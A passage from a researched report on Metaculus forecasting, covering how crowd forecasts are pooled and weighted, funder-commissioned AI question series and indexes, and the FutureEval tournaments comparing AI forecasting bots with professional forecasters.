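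In the critic's figures from July 2018, the Metaculus Prediction was 0.001 behind at resolution, nearly a tie, and 0.009 behind over all times. The average over all times is more useful to someone who might consult the site on any day, because a score at resolution mostly measures whether a forecast was updated to reflect the news.

By March 2023, the Metaculus Prediction was ahead on the full set of questions when scored over all times, at 0.120 against 0.126, and its lead was wider on the small number of questions about AI. On yes-or-no questions as a whole, the differences were small enough that the choice of dates could change which forecast did better, so these results don't show that either was always better.

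### Using only the best forecasters

A simpler way to use track records is to count only the top few forecasters. A Metaculus employee, who disclosed the connection, tested this on old yes-or-no questions. The employee ranked each question's forecasters by their reputation before the question began, then recalculated the Community Prediction using only the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, and again using everyone else. Both versions kept the usual recency weights.

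The sample included 1,033 questions with at least 50 forecasters, but only 175 had at least 200 and 27 had at least 600. Small groups of top forecasters almost always had worse average Brier scores than the full Community Prediction. The top five did worse than even the rest of the crowd. Groups of 20 or more top forecasters beat the rest of the crowd on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but no group did so on questions with 200 or more.

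The Community Prediction was always more accurate with the top forecasters than without them, and randomly chosen groups of the same size did much worse. Removing the forecasters with the lowest reputations made the Community Prediction slightly less accurate. Newcomers started with a reputation of −0.5, so this may have removed new forecasters more than bad ones.

A large crowd can beat a small group of better forecasters because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose top forecasters typically miss the true probability by 8 percentage points and ordinary ones by 15. If their errors are independent, an average of five top forecasters typically misses by 8/√5, or 3.6 points, and an average of 100 ordinary ones by 15/√100, or 1.5. Real forecasters share some errors, which don't cancel out, so the advantage of a large crowd is smaller in practice.

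A reader objected that the recency weights might explain the whole result. If top forecasters update their forecasts less often than the crowd, a group of ten may contain mostly old forecasts, while a crowd of 200 nearly always includes someone who has seen today's news. In a group of ten, the formula also gives the newest three forecasts just over half the weight, so the group's forecast depends on very few people. The test therefore compared how recent the forecasts were as well as how good the forecasters were.

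The reader proposed comparing the groups only when many people had recently updated their forecasts, and deciding in advance how to rank forecasters. A new test would also use different data because in June 2025 Metaculus changed its rules for automatically withdrawing old forecasts. The change should leave fewer stale forecasts from top forecasters, but it might also leave some groups with too few members.

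Another weakness is the reputation score, which mixes skill with how early and how often people took part. Ranking people by their Brier or log scores, or ranking them separately on each subject, might identify better groups. In 2014, Mannes and colleagues found a small advantage for select crowds across 90 data sets, but they measured it by average absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule.

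The results also don't show that paying a small group is a bad idea. The people in the test were mostly unpaid and chose when to update, while Pro Forecasters work on assigned questions and have to explain their reasoning. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* puts Pro Forecasters ahead of AI systems, and AI systems close to the Community Prediction. This suggests a paid group can beat the crowd, though payment and effort may explain the advantage as much as selection does.

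### Pooling the odds instead of taking a median

The Metaculus Prediction differed from the Community Prediction in several ways, so its results don't show how much the weights contributed. People have therefore tested other ways of combining the same forecasts.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. Forecasts of 50% and 90% have odds of 1 and 9, whose geometric mean is 3, so the pooled forecast is 75%. An ordinary average gives 70%. One reason supporters prefer the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether forecasts are updated before or after pooling. If news triples everyone's odds, the pooled odds become 9, or 90%, either way. An ordinary average gives 85.7% if people update first, to 75% and 96.4%, and 87.5% if they average first.

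On the 856 questions, the geometric mean's Brier score was 0.005 better than the weighted median's, and its log score was also slightly better. The Brier gap is bigger than the one Metaculus reported for its own algorithm in 2021, and calculating the geometric mean doesn't require any information about forecasters' track records.

In the earlier test on about 850 questions, where recency weights beat equal ones, the Metaculus Prediction came first, ahead of the geometric mean and the median. The tester concluded that weighting forecasters by quality is better than weighting them by recency, and that the choice of weights matters more than the pooling method. But the Metaculus Prediction also extremised, so the weights may not explain its lead. The tester later added that the algorithm had been underperforming more recently.

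In that test, the geometric mean of the probabilities did better than the geometric mean of the odds. This method is inconsistent because its probabilities for Yes and No can add up to less than 100%. For forecasts of 1% and 30%, it gives about 5% for Yes and 83% for No. It worked because it lowered the forecasts, and Metaculus forecasters tended to overestimate the chance of Yes. Its advantage had disappeared in a later rerun of the test.

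### Does extremising help?

In a comparison on Metaculus data, an extremised geometric mean at first did slightly worse than the plain one. With a smaller power of 1.5, it did better on recent questions. A critic replied that unless a crowd is perfectly calibrated, you can always find a power that would have improved its past forecasts.

By Metaculus' own measure, the community was 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards. A power chosen from the early years would therefore have corrected for underconfidence that had mostly disappeared. The critic then ran a fairer test, choosing the power that worked best on the previous 100 questions and applying it to later ones. Over about 200 questions, the extremised forecast did marginally better than the median and the plain geometric mean, but the critic considered the three practically indistinguishable.

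Extremising also tends to produce small gains and occasional large losses. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 turns a forecast of 90% into 96.4%. The Brier score then improves by about 0.009 if the event happens and worsens by 0.12 if it doesn't, so the change improves the average score only if events forecast at 90% happen more than about 93% of the time.

Extremising can also push forecasts away from the rate at which questions resolve Yes, instead of away from 50%. *MetaculR_aggregated_forecasts*, a documentation page for the MetaculR package, includes a method that takes account of this base rate, and cites a figure of 36% from about 900 questions. With a power of 1.5, extremising away from 36% raises a forecast of 40% to 42%, whereas extremising away from 50% lowers it to 35%.

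After passing a million predictions, Metaculus invited outsiders to look for improvements. Metaculus' *The Million Prediction Hackathon Winners* reports that Peter Wildeford beat the Metaculus Prediction by averaging log odds and extremising only certain forecasts. Vasily Artyukhov found that it helped somewhat to extremise the Community Prediction more when forecasts were close together in time. Javier Prieto and Sarthak Agrawal worked on weights that combined reputation, recency, and how often and how much each person changed their forecasts.

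### Why Metaculus dropped it and what remains

Metaculus deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024. Its FAQ gives no reason, but the timing suggests a connection with the rewrite of the site, which *A Massive Rewrite, A Slate of Improvements, and Going Open Source* (Sylvain, 2024) announced on 7 October. In a plan for the site, Sylvain Chevalier wrote that the rewrite had cut or simplified some less-used features.

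The same plan included a new way of combining forecasts that would be simple, legible, accurate, and robust to manipulation and noise. Chevalier also argued that people need to understand where a forecast comes from to make good use of it. The Metaculus Prediction was hard to explain and often no more accurate than a median, so it fitted these aims poorly. That is plausibly why Metaculus dropped it, but Metaculus hasn't confirmed this.

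Metaculus still shows the record of the old algorithm's forecasts in its Aggregation Explorer, a tool for viewing different combinations of a question's forecasts. Metaculus's data interface also provides combined forecasts, weighted either by recency or equally. Metaculus has published the site's code, so outsiders can examine it and suggest changes.

Metaculus hasn't replaced the Metaculus Prediction with another public headline forecast based on reputation. In 2026, the Community Prediction still uses only recency weights, and track records affect Metaculus' forecasts mainly through its choice of Pro Forecasters. Chevalier suggested giving better forecasters more weight on questions about cause and effect that can never resolve, so Metaculus hadn't rejected the idea in principle. Metaculus still writes in its FAQ that track records "are incorporated into the Metaculus Prediction", which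 readers could mistake for the number on the question page.

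## Running question series and tournaments on AI with funders

The best-known AI questions on Metaculus began with individual users, such as Aguirre, but organisations can also pay Metaculus for forecasts on subjects that matter to them. Metaculus then writes a set of questions, recruits forecasters and presents the results.

### How the AI questions multiplied

In July 2019, Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for work on forecasting machine learning (Good Ventures, *Metaculus — AI Forecasting Tournament*, 2019). Later that year, Metaculus opened a separate site for AI questions and kept those questions off its main feed. The site's forecasters were top Metaculus users and AI safety experts. Metaculus followed the site with a public tournament in December 2020.

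The consultancy Arb Research compiled the *Long list of AI questions*, which recommends that Open Philanthropy feed the questions into forecasting projects. Will Aldred, a Metaculus analyst, turned some of them into questions that people could forecast. These became the core of Metaculus' *Future of AI* series, which opened in January 2024 and runs until 2048.

By July 2026, Metaculus listed 41 question series, and 13 of them were clearly about AI. Those 13 had 402 questions, 32% of the total for all series. The largest covered demonstrations of AI abilities (71 questions), the AI business (63) and technical benchmarks (62). These counts leave out tournaments and the many questions that belong to no series, and they may include some questions twice, so the 32% isn't AI's share of the whole platform. According to Metaculus' *Pro Forecasters*, the platform has more than 11,000 resolved questions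 on all subjects. In early 2023, Metaculus counted only 152 resolved questions on AI.

### What a partner pays for

Metaculus starts a project by asking the partner to describe its problem, then prepares a proposal and develops the questions. For example, if a foundation were deciding whether to pay for software developers to retrain, a forecast of how many people will work as software developers in 2030 could help. Asking "How will AI affect programmers?" wouldn't help much.

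The partner can then ask the public, Pro Forecasters, or both to forecast the questions. Public questions attract more people and a wider range of views. Pros have to explain their forecasts, so the partner can see which assumptions matter and disagree with them. Pros also work on private question sets, which suit a company that doesn't want competitors to know what it is worried about. However, outsiders can't check how accurate those private forecasts were.

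Prizes can reward accuracy, useful comments or both. The partner receives probabilities, written reasoning and usually a report or web page that presents them.

Metaculus controls the wording of questions, and only its administrators can resolve them, so a partner can't declare its preferred answer correct. But the partner chooses the subject and can comment on drafts. This gives the partner a lot of influence before anyone forecasts, as the projects below show.

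### Forecasting AI Progress, 2020 to 2023

Metaculus' public tournament *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) grew out of Open Philanthropy's commission. It opened on 9 December 2020 with $50,000 in prizes. *Launching the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament* gave mid-April 2021 as the planned end, but the tournament's page gives 1 May 2023.

Three rounds of about 30 questions each covered the short, medium and long term. The top five forecasters shared $7,000 in the short-term round, $9,000 in the medium-term round and $7,500 in the long-term round. Another $20,000 went to the top five across all the rounds, and $6,500 to the five best essays. Three of the six advisory board members worked at OpenAI, one of the companies whose progress the questions would partly measure.

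Open Philanthropy also recommended a contract of $121,124 for Hypermind, another forecasting company, to run a parallel tournament. The questions covered computer hardware, benchmark results, research trends and the economic effects of AI.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), a review on the funder's website, analysed the 69 of the 111 commissioned questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto used the old Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed.

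To test for bias, Prieto looked at where each answer fell on the forecast curve. If the forecasts were unbiased and well calibrated, a tenth of the answers should fall below the 10th percentile, another tenth between the 10th and 20th, and so on. Across all the questions, the results were consistent with this, but different kinds of questions had errors in opposite directions. Forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though this could have been chance.

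One reading is that AI improved quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lagged. Prieto doubted that some of the other indicators measured AI progress. The questions on computing power used a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the leading machines had no graphics chips, which AI training usually uses. The number of papers published over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on a field's growth.

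About 70% of the forecasts did better than a flat curve, but their average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on Metaculus. The forecasts that were too optimistic were often far too optimistic. When an answer fell below the median, it was below the 10th percentile more than half the time. With well-calibrated forecasts, that would happen one time in five.

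Cash prizes didn't guarantee good forecasts. On 11 numeric or date questions from the earlier AI site, the average log score was 1.77, two and a half times as high. That could be because AI experts took part, but with so few questions, it could equally be because the questions were easier.

Some of the tournament's questions resolved only after Metaculus had judged the contest and paid the winners. Metaculus told entrants that these questions usually had time frames of more than two years. Accuracy on them therefore couldn't affect the prizes, even though the tournament was partly meant to forecast distant developments.

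### Forecasting the parts of a scenario

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. Metaculus intended it to help American policymakers reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how fast AI advanced and how well companies and countries cooperated. Experts then suggested developments that would make each scenario more likely, and the organisers wrote questions about the twenty or so that mattered most.

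About 20 people took part, in teams that each included at least one Pro Forecaster. The median chance they gave that more than ten developers would be at the forefront of AI in 2030 was 51% or 68%, depending on the policy on computer hardware. An average of only five or six people forecast on each question, and they had discussed it together. If two of them had misjudged the policy, the median could have moved a long way, so the 17-point difference is a weaker guide to choosing between policies than it looks. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the figures as fully authoritative.

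A separate 2025 project used the same name. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, published two scenarios of its own. In one, people get most of the benefits of general AI from powerful tools that don't act independently. In the other, development is decentralised and concentrates on defensive technologies. Metaculus opened questions about milestones in each scenario and offered $5,000 to the eight people who wrote the best comments. Aguirre and Deger Turan, the chief executive of Metaculus, had contributed to the scenarios through interviews or feedback.

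Another scenario, *AI 2027*, predicts that AI agents will begin to automate AI research in 2027 and set off an arms race between the United States and China. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a question series on the scenario's main milestones, including AI capabilities, the race between the two countries and government oversight. The scenario's authors advised on the questions, and Metaculus invited others to suggest more. The series had 16 questions in July 2026.

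Questions like these let people test a story in pieces. But a scenario can be unlikely even if each of its parts is likely. Suppose it needs five milestones, each with a 70% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is

0.7⁵ = 17%.

If the same cause drives all five milestones, the chance that all of them happen could be as high as 70%. From separate forecasts of each milestone, Metaculus can't tell whether they share a cause. It would need conditional pairs, or a question on whether all five will happen.

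### The labour automation project, 2026

On 20 April 2026, Metaculus launched a web page of forecasts about AI and American jobs, in partnership with Renaissance Philanthropy and the Schultz Family Foundation. The page drew on a tournament with 93 questions about employment, wages, education and the wider economy. Its intended readers included policymakers, teachers, employers and people choosing careers.

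According to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, staff chose the occupations to include jobs that researchers had rated as more and less exposed to AI, jobs that the media had discussed, and large groups of workers. Thirty-three people gave advice, including one from each partner. Anyone could forecast, and five Pros also took part.

Metaculus split the tournament's $35,000 prize pool into three parts to try to deal with the long wait for answers. It set aside $5,000 for comments posted before September 2026, $10,000 for questions that close by the end of 2030, and $20,000 for questions that close later. Unlike in the 2020 tournament, Metaculus will pay for accuracy only once the answers are known, so the largest prizes won't arrive until 2036.

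The table gives some of the forecasts for 2035 in October 2026, from Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026). Changes are relative to 2025.

| Forecast for 2035 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in US employment | −12.8% | −3.3% | +3.5% | 53 |
| The same, if progress on AI benchmarks stagnates | −6.5% | −0.8% | +4.3% | 40 |
| Change in number of software developers | −31.1% | −11.0% | +6.2% | 56 |
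| Change in number of registered nurses | +1.0% | +13.3% | +30.9% | 49 |
| Unemployment rate among new graduates | 9.2% | 11.8% | 14.8% | 48 |

Metaculus compares the first forecast with a projection by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expects employment to grow by about 3% over the decade. Metaculus treats this figure as a rough guide to what would happen if AI had little effect. The gap between the medians is about six points, but the official projection is just inside the middle half of the community's forecast.

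The second row is a better test of how much of the gap comes from AI. If AI benchmarks stagnated, forecasters would still expect employment to fall by 0.8%. Further AI progress therefore seems to account for about 2.5 points of the gap. The rest could come from employers making more use of existing AI, or from forecasters disagreeing with the official projection for other reasons. The two rows also come from different forecasters, so the 2.5 points is uncertain. Metaculus plans to compare answers from the same people, probably the Pros.

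Patrick Molgaard, one of the Pros, expects workers to lose their jobs more slowly than AI's abilities alone would suggest. Photographic processing jobs took five years to fall by half after 2010, even though digital cameras had made most of the work unnecessary. Another Pro, Ľuboš Saloky, forecast that employment would fall by about 11% by 2035, counting the effect of people who give up looking for work. A partner planning for either outcome can learn more from these arguments than from the median forecast.

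The forecasts also changed a lot in six months. At the launch, Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported that forecasters expected the number of restaurant servers to grow by 2035, and trade school and community college awards to rise by 26%. By October, they expected 6% fewer servers and only 9% more awards. Some of the change may be a response to news, but a small crowd's forecast can also change because different people take part. With 53 forecasters and the usual recency weights, about eight people hold half the weight on the main employment question. If the five Pros were the last to update, they would hold a third of the total weight.

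At the launch, Metaculus also reported forecasts that the "most AI-exposed" occupations would shrink by 17.2% and the least exposed would grow by 4.6%. According to the methodology page, these groups are the three occupations with the lowest employment forecasts and the three with the highest. The first group's figure was bound to be lower whatever forecasters thought about AI, so the comparison does not test whether exposure to AI reduces employment. By the same method, the October figures are −11.4% and +7.1%.

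### The AGI readiness index

Some partners ask questions that nobody can define precisely, such as whether the world will be ready for AGI. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) introduced a way to combine several precise questions into one number between −100 and 100. Whoever creates an index weights each question by how informative it is and gives it a direction based on whether a Yes would be good or bad news.

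The first index was about readiness for AGI in 2030. In November 2024, people at The Curve, an AI conference, imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and chose three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before it did. They narrowed their suggestions to eight questions, and each person divided ten points among them. A law that would require companies to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be more open tied for first place with a public list of AI safety incidents.

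Hickman describes the index as a weighted average. The simplest way to put a probability on the scale is to count a certain Yes as 100, a certain No as −100 and a 50% forecast as 0. The formula is then

Index = sum of [w × d × 100 × (2p − 1)] / sum of w,

where p is the forecast, w is the weight, and d is 1 if a Yes is good news and −1 if it is bad. Here is an invented index with three questions.

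| Question | Forecast | Good or bad news | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a law require safety audits? | 30% | Good | 5 | −40 | −200 |
| Will there be a public list of incidents? | 70% | Good | 3 | +40 | +120 |
| Will thieves copy a leading AI model? | 60% | Bad | 2 | −20 | −40 |

The last column adds up to −120. Dividing by the total weight of 10 gives an index of −12. If the forecast for the law rose from 30% to 50%, its value would become 0 and the index would rise to +8. The same rise in the forecast for the incident list would raise the index by only 12 points, because that question has a smaller weight.

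An index shows at a glance whether forecasters have become more hopeful, but people can easily read too much into its level. A value of 0 could mean that every question stands at 50%, or that half the important safeguards are certain and the other half are impossible, so it doesn't show that the world is half ready. An average also lets good news on one question cancel out bad news on another, even if the world needs both safeguards. For example, an incident list might do little good if nobody had the power to act on it.

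The workshop assumed that AGI would arrive in 2030, but the questions don't necessarily do so. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* announced a question on whether a global treaty to share the benefits of AI will exist before 2 January 2030. The forecast includes futures in which AI progress slows and governments lose interest. If governments are more likely to act when AGI is close, the index understates how ready they would be in the case people care about.

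Hickman accepted that authors might choose weights by intuition, and hoped readers would argue about them. She also announced plans for an index on China's AI capabilities and another on AI for the public good. Metaculus listed neither in July 2026. The three indexes it did list were the readiness index, a 21-question index on how quickly society adopts AI, and an index on threats to American democracy.

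### From early signs to distant events

Partners often care about events decades away, and short-term questions are supposed to help people forecast them. If an early event would make a later one much more likely, people can watch for the early event and revise their forecast of the later one.

The Forecasting Research Institute worked on ways to choose such questions between May 2022 and October 2023, and its work led to the conditional trees on Metaculus. A good indicator is one whose answer would change people's minds. Suppose forecasters give a distant catastrophe a 2% chance, and are considering two indicators:

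| Indicator | Chance of Yes | Catastrophe if Yes | Catastrophe if No | Average change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 6% | 1% | 1.6 points |
| B | 50% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 0.2 points |

Both are consistent with the overall forecast of 2%. For indicator A, 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. The forecast would rise by 4 points if the answer were Yes and fall by 1 point if it were No, an average change of 1.6 points. By this simple measure, A is eight times as informative as B, although the answer to B is harder to guess.

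But these figures come from the forecasters' beliefs. If the forecasters are wrong about how the early event affects the later one, the indicator will appear very informative but mislead them. The readiness index has even less support, since it can be built without estimating these conditional probabilities.

Little evidence exists so far on whether success with short-term questions carries over to distant ones. Prieto found no clear drop in accuracy between AI questions that resolved less than a year after closing and those that took about two years, which is mildly encouraging. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* leaves open how short-term accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years, which the institute hopes to learn as questions about 2030 resolve. Applying those results to forecasts for 2100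 would require further extrapolation.

Prieto also found that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but not the economic effects of AI. Over that period, higher-than-expected scores were a poor indicator that economic change would also come early. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the pattern may not have lasted.

### Have the forecasts changed any decisions?

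The clearest official use of Metaculus forecasts is outside AI. Metaculus (2025) reported that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had for the first time included combined probability estimates in its outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season. Eight Pro Forecasters supplied the agency with regular forecasts and analysis. This shows that officials found the estimates good enough to publish, but not that they changed any decision because of them, such as how much vaccine to buy.

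Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, has used forecasts from its Metaculus contests mainly to judge the forecasters, so it could benefit even if it had no use for the forecasts themselves. The first contest led to several job offers for top performers. The 2026 contest had a $30,000 prize pool and included a question about layoffs at AI companies (Bridgewater, 2026).

No partner in the AI projects described above seems to have said publicly that a forecast changed its plans. The labour forecasts have attracted attention, for example on the AI policy podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Turan, 2026), but a discussion with the chief executive of Metaculus isn't evidence that anyone acted on them. Some uses may be confidential. *Powerful Predictions*, an essay on AI forecasting, notes that policy work can draw on forecasts without mentioning them, so it is hard to tell how much they are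 used. In *Comment on Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, a supporter of forecasting research acknowledges that fitting forecasts about policies to decision-makers' needs is still a big challenge.

Partners could make a forecast's influence easier to judge by committing in advance to how they will respond to it. A foundation might announce that it will double its spending on retraining if the forecast for graduate unemployment in 2030 rises above 12%, and keep it unchanged if the forecast falls below 9%. The median forecast was 10.3% in October 2026. Such a commitment would let outsiders see whether the forecast had any effect, and the foundation would find out early whether the question mattered to its decision.

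### When the partner chooses the subject

Commissions can support work that few volunteers would do, such as writing dozens of linked questions on American occupations, checking the government's job classifications and updating forecasts for ten years. A partner with a decision to make can also keep Metaculus from asking about things that are easy to measure but don't matter to anyone.

However, accurate answers can give a misleading picture if the questions are one-sided. The Future of Life Institute wanted to know which policies would reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the workshop looked for them. An AI company might have paid for questions about medical discoveries that the same policies would delay. Both sets of forecasts could be perfectly calibrated and yet leave policymakers with opposite impressions.

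The AI 2027 series has a milder version of this problem. The scenario's authors know best what they meant, so their advice probably made the questions fairer tests of it. But even if every forecast were low, the series would keep readers thinking about that scenario instead of others that have no series. Metaculus has invited suggestions for more questions, but this will help only if people who expect a different future submit some.

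Besides the 2019 contract, Open Philanthropy recommended a $5.5 million grant to improve the platform, partly because it wanted better tools for planning against extreme risks from AI. There is no sign that it interfered with the wording or resolution of any question, and it published Prieto's unflattering review of the tournament it had paid for on its own website. It influenced the platform by deciding that AI progress deserved so many questions.

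Metaculus can reduce this influence by letting other people choose the questions. Readers of Astral Codex Ten suggested all the questions in the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which had a $10,000 prize pool and covered AI along with politics and culture. Readers have their own interests, though, and are unlikely to suggest 15 questions about the employment of janitors, lawyers and nurses. For a commissioned series, Metaculus could reserve a few places for critics of the partner's view and publish the questions it rejected.

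## Tournaments in which AI systems forecast

Metaculus also runs tournaments for bots, which are programs that use AI models to research and forecast questions on their own. The programme began in 2024 as the AI Forecasting Benchmark, and Metaculus relaunched it as FutureEval in February 2026 (Metaculus, 2026). It aims to measure how accurately AI can forecast and how it compares with people. Most AI benchmarks use questions with known answers, which a model may have seen in training. Nobody knows the answers to FutureEval's questions when the bots forecast, so the bots can't have memorised them, but Metaculus has to wait weeks or months for the results.

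### The parts of FutureEval

For the model leaderboard, Metaculus gives the major AI models one fixed prompt on most of its open questions and scores them as the questions resolve. Differences in score should mostly reflect the models, although the prompt may suit some better than others. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI would overtake the Metaculus community by April and the Pro Forecasters by mid-2027. The first date seems to have been slightly early, since the best model on the leaderboard in May was still approaching the Community Prediction, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

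In the main bot tournament, outside developers enter bots they have designed. Metaculus holds it three times a year, with a $50,000 prize pool and 300 to 500 questions each time. Some of the questions come from the main site.

MiniBench is a smaller contest that restarts every two weeks, with about 60 questions and a $1,000 prize pool. Software writes and resolves all the questions. Metaculus expects this to make the results slightly noisier, but developers find out within weeks whether a change to their bot helped. The three seasonal tournaments and a year of MiniBenches together offer about $175,000 in prizes.

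Forecasts by the Metaculus community and by Pros provide the human baselines.

### Rules and free credits

Bots in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* must forecast without human involvement. Developers may improve their bot during a season, but they can't adjust its individual forecasts. A bot has to post a comment explaining its reasoning with every forecast, and each user can have only one bot eligible for prizes. Developers must also share their code or a description of how the bot works, and let someone from Metaculus inspect the code.

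The schedule makes it hard for people to cheat by entering forecasts manually. In spring 2026, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed each one after 90 minutes.

OpenAI and Anthropic donate credits that developers can use to run the companies' models, and by summer 2026 Google did too. This makes the contest affordable for amateurs, and hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026. But the donors make many of the models in the contest, and free credits affect which models developers choose, so a model's popularity among successful bots depends partly on who pays for its use. Metaculus expected to ask developers to use fewer OpenAI credits in the summer because these had run out faster than the others.

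### How Metaculus compares bots with Pros

In spring 2026, Metaculus gave ten Pros and all the bots the same 99 scored questions, chosen mostly at random from each week's upcoming bot questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes, so they could use slightly more recent news. Neither side could see the other's forecasts.

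Metaculus then compared a team of bots with the team of Pros. It ranked the bots by total spot Peer score on the questions that the Pros hadn't answered, and put the top ten in the bot team. Choosing the ten that did best on the questions that both bots and Pros answered would have rewarded luck on those questions.

Metaculus combined each team's forecasts using the methods it uses for the Community Prediction, such as rescaled medians for multiple-choice questions and averaged curves for numeric ones, but without the recency weights. Each question then received a head-to-head score, which is negative when the Pros gave more probability to what happened than the other team did.

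The table gives the bot team's average score in each season that included a comparison with Pros. If the 95% confidence interval lies entirely below zero, the Pros' lead was probably not just luck.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to +1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
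| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to +2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to +6.1 |

The Pros clearly won three of the first four seasons. Those seasons show no clear trend, and Metaculus notes that the true gap could have been about 15 points throughout. The improvement of almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is much harder to explain by chance, because it is about four times its standard error.

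*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, contains the newest result. It reported a two-sided p-value of 0.935, which implies the interval in the table. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. Wilson also found no significant change since the spring.

### The spring 2026 results in full

Metaculus asked 327 questions between January and April 2026 and annulled 30 of them, leaving 297. The topics included Tesla's deliveries, the price of petrol and whether OpenAI would file to go public. Wilson's analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), came out on 2 September. It counts 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers.

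The Pros' lead of 1.25 points was very small. If the Pros gave the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a 60% probability, a lead of that size would mean the bots gave it 59.3%. With the gap from the second quarter of 2025, the bots would have given it 49%.

The lead was also very uncertain. The width of the interval implies that the score typically varied by about 18 points between questions, so 99 questions weren't enough to measure a lead this small. With the same variation, Metaculus would need about 800 shared questions for an average lead of 1.25 points to be statistically significant. The variation was about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025, so the bots' forecasts had since become much more similar to the Pros' on individual questions, as well as closer in average accuracy.

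The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. This could happen if the Pros were generally a little more confident, since confident forecasters often win by a little and occasionally lose by a lot. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numeric ones, but Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from such small samples.

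On numeric questions, some developers had learned to draw probability curves with a spike at every whole number, which raises the density at the answer without requiring any knowledge of it. People can't practically do this by hand. When Metaculus found a question with this problem, it switched to scoring the probability of each possible value.

Metaculus also ranked the Pros and bots individually by their total scores on the shared questions. Nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. The top bot, GreeneiBot2, averaged 20.5 points, compared with 25.3 for the top Pro. But ranking by totals penalises bots for missing questions. The bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2, higher than six of the Pros, but finished 15th because it answered only 71 questions. By summer, only four Pros were ahead of every bot.

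The bots did better as a team because combining their forecasts removed some of their individual errors. The top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The Pros could discuss the questions and see each other's forecasts, so their errors probably overlapped more, and combining their forecasts may have helped less.

Larger teams of bots did worse. In the summer, the team of ten scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus found the opposite with human forecasters, where small groups with the best records usually did worse than the whole crowd. Many bots run on the same few models and read the same news, so adding more of them probably cancels out few errors, while the weaker bots pull the median away from the better forecasts.

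### What makes a bot accurate

Developers surround an AI model with code, called scaffolding, that controls how it researches a question and turns its answers into a forecast. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) reports that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models, but that it can't make an outdated model competitive.

Metaculus's own bots use very little scaffolding. They search for news, send the model the same prompt of about 30 lines five times, and combine the answers. The prompt tells the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the question could resolve either way. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

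These simple bots used to rank near the top. The best one came first in the first quarter of 2025 and second of 96 in the next quarter. The best one placed 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus attributes the decline to better scaffolding among competitors, but newer models may be another reason. Metaculus left its own bots unchanged all season, while other developers could upgrade theirs. The best simple bot used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while nine of the ten highest-placed outside developers who answered a survey used the newer GPT-5.4.

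Astral Codex Ten used the nine-month figure to estimate that the best bots would have scored about 31 on the model leaderboard in July 2026, compared with 36 for the Pros, and would have caught up in about six months. But several people in the field thought nine months was too low. By November, when Astral Codex Ten published *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, its author thought that specialised systems already matched the best people and that ordinary models were about six months behind.

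Metaculus surveys bot developers after each season. In autumn 2025, 39 replied, and Metaculus concluded that scaffolding makes a much larger difference when everyone uses the leading models. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, on the spring 2026 season, covers 48 developers. Of 33 features tested, using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with a bot's score, at 0.42. Four features were statistically significant when tested individually, but one or two would be by luck in 33 tests, and none remained significant after Metaculus corrected for the number of tests. Only prize winners had to answer the survey, so the replies don't represent all the bots.

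Metaculus' experiments with its own bots are better evidence, because Metaculus can change one thing at a time. It ran eight models with and without a setting that made them reason for longer, and all eight scored higher with the setting on. If the setting made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The models answered the same questions, so the true chance is higher, but the result still suggests that longer reasoning helps.

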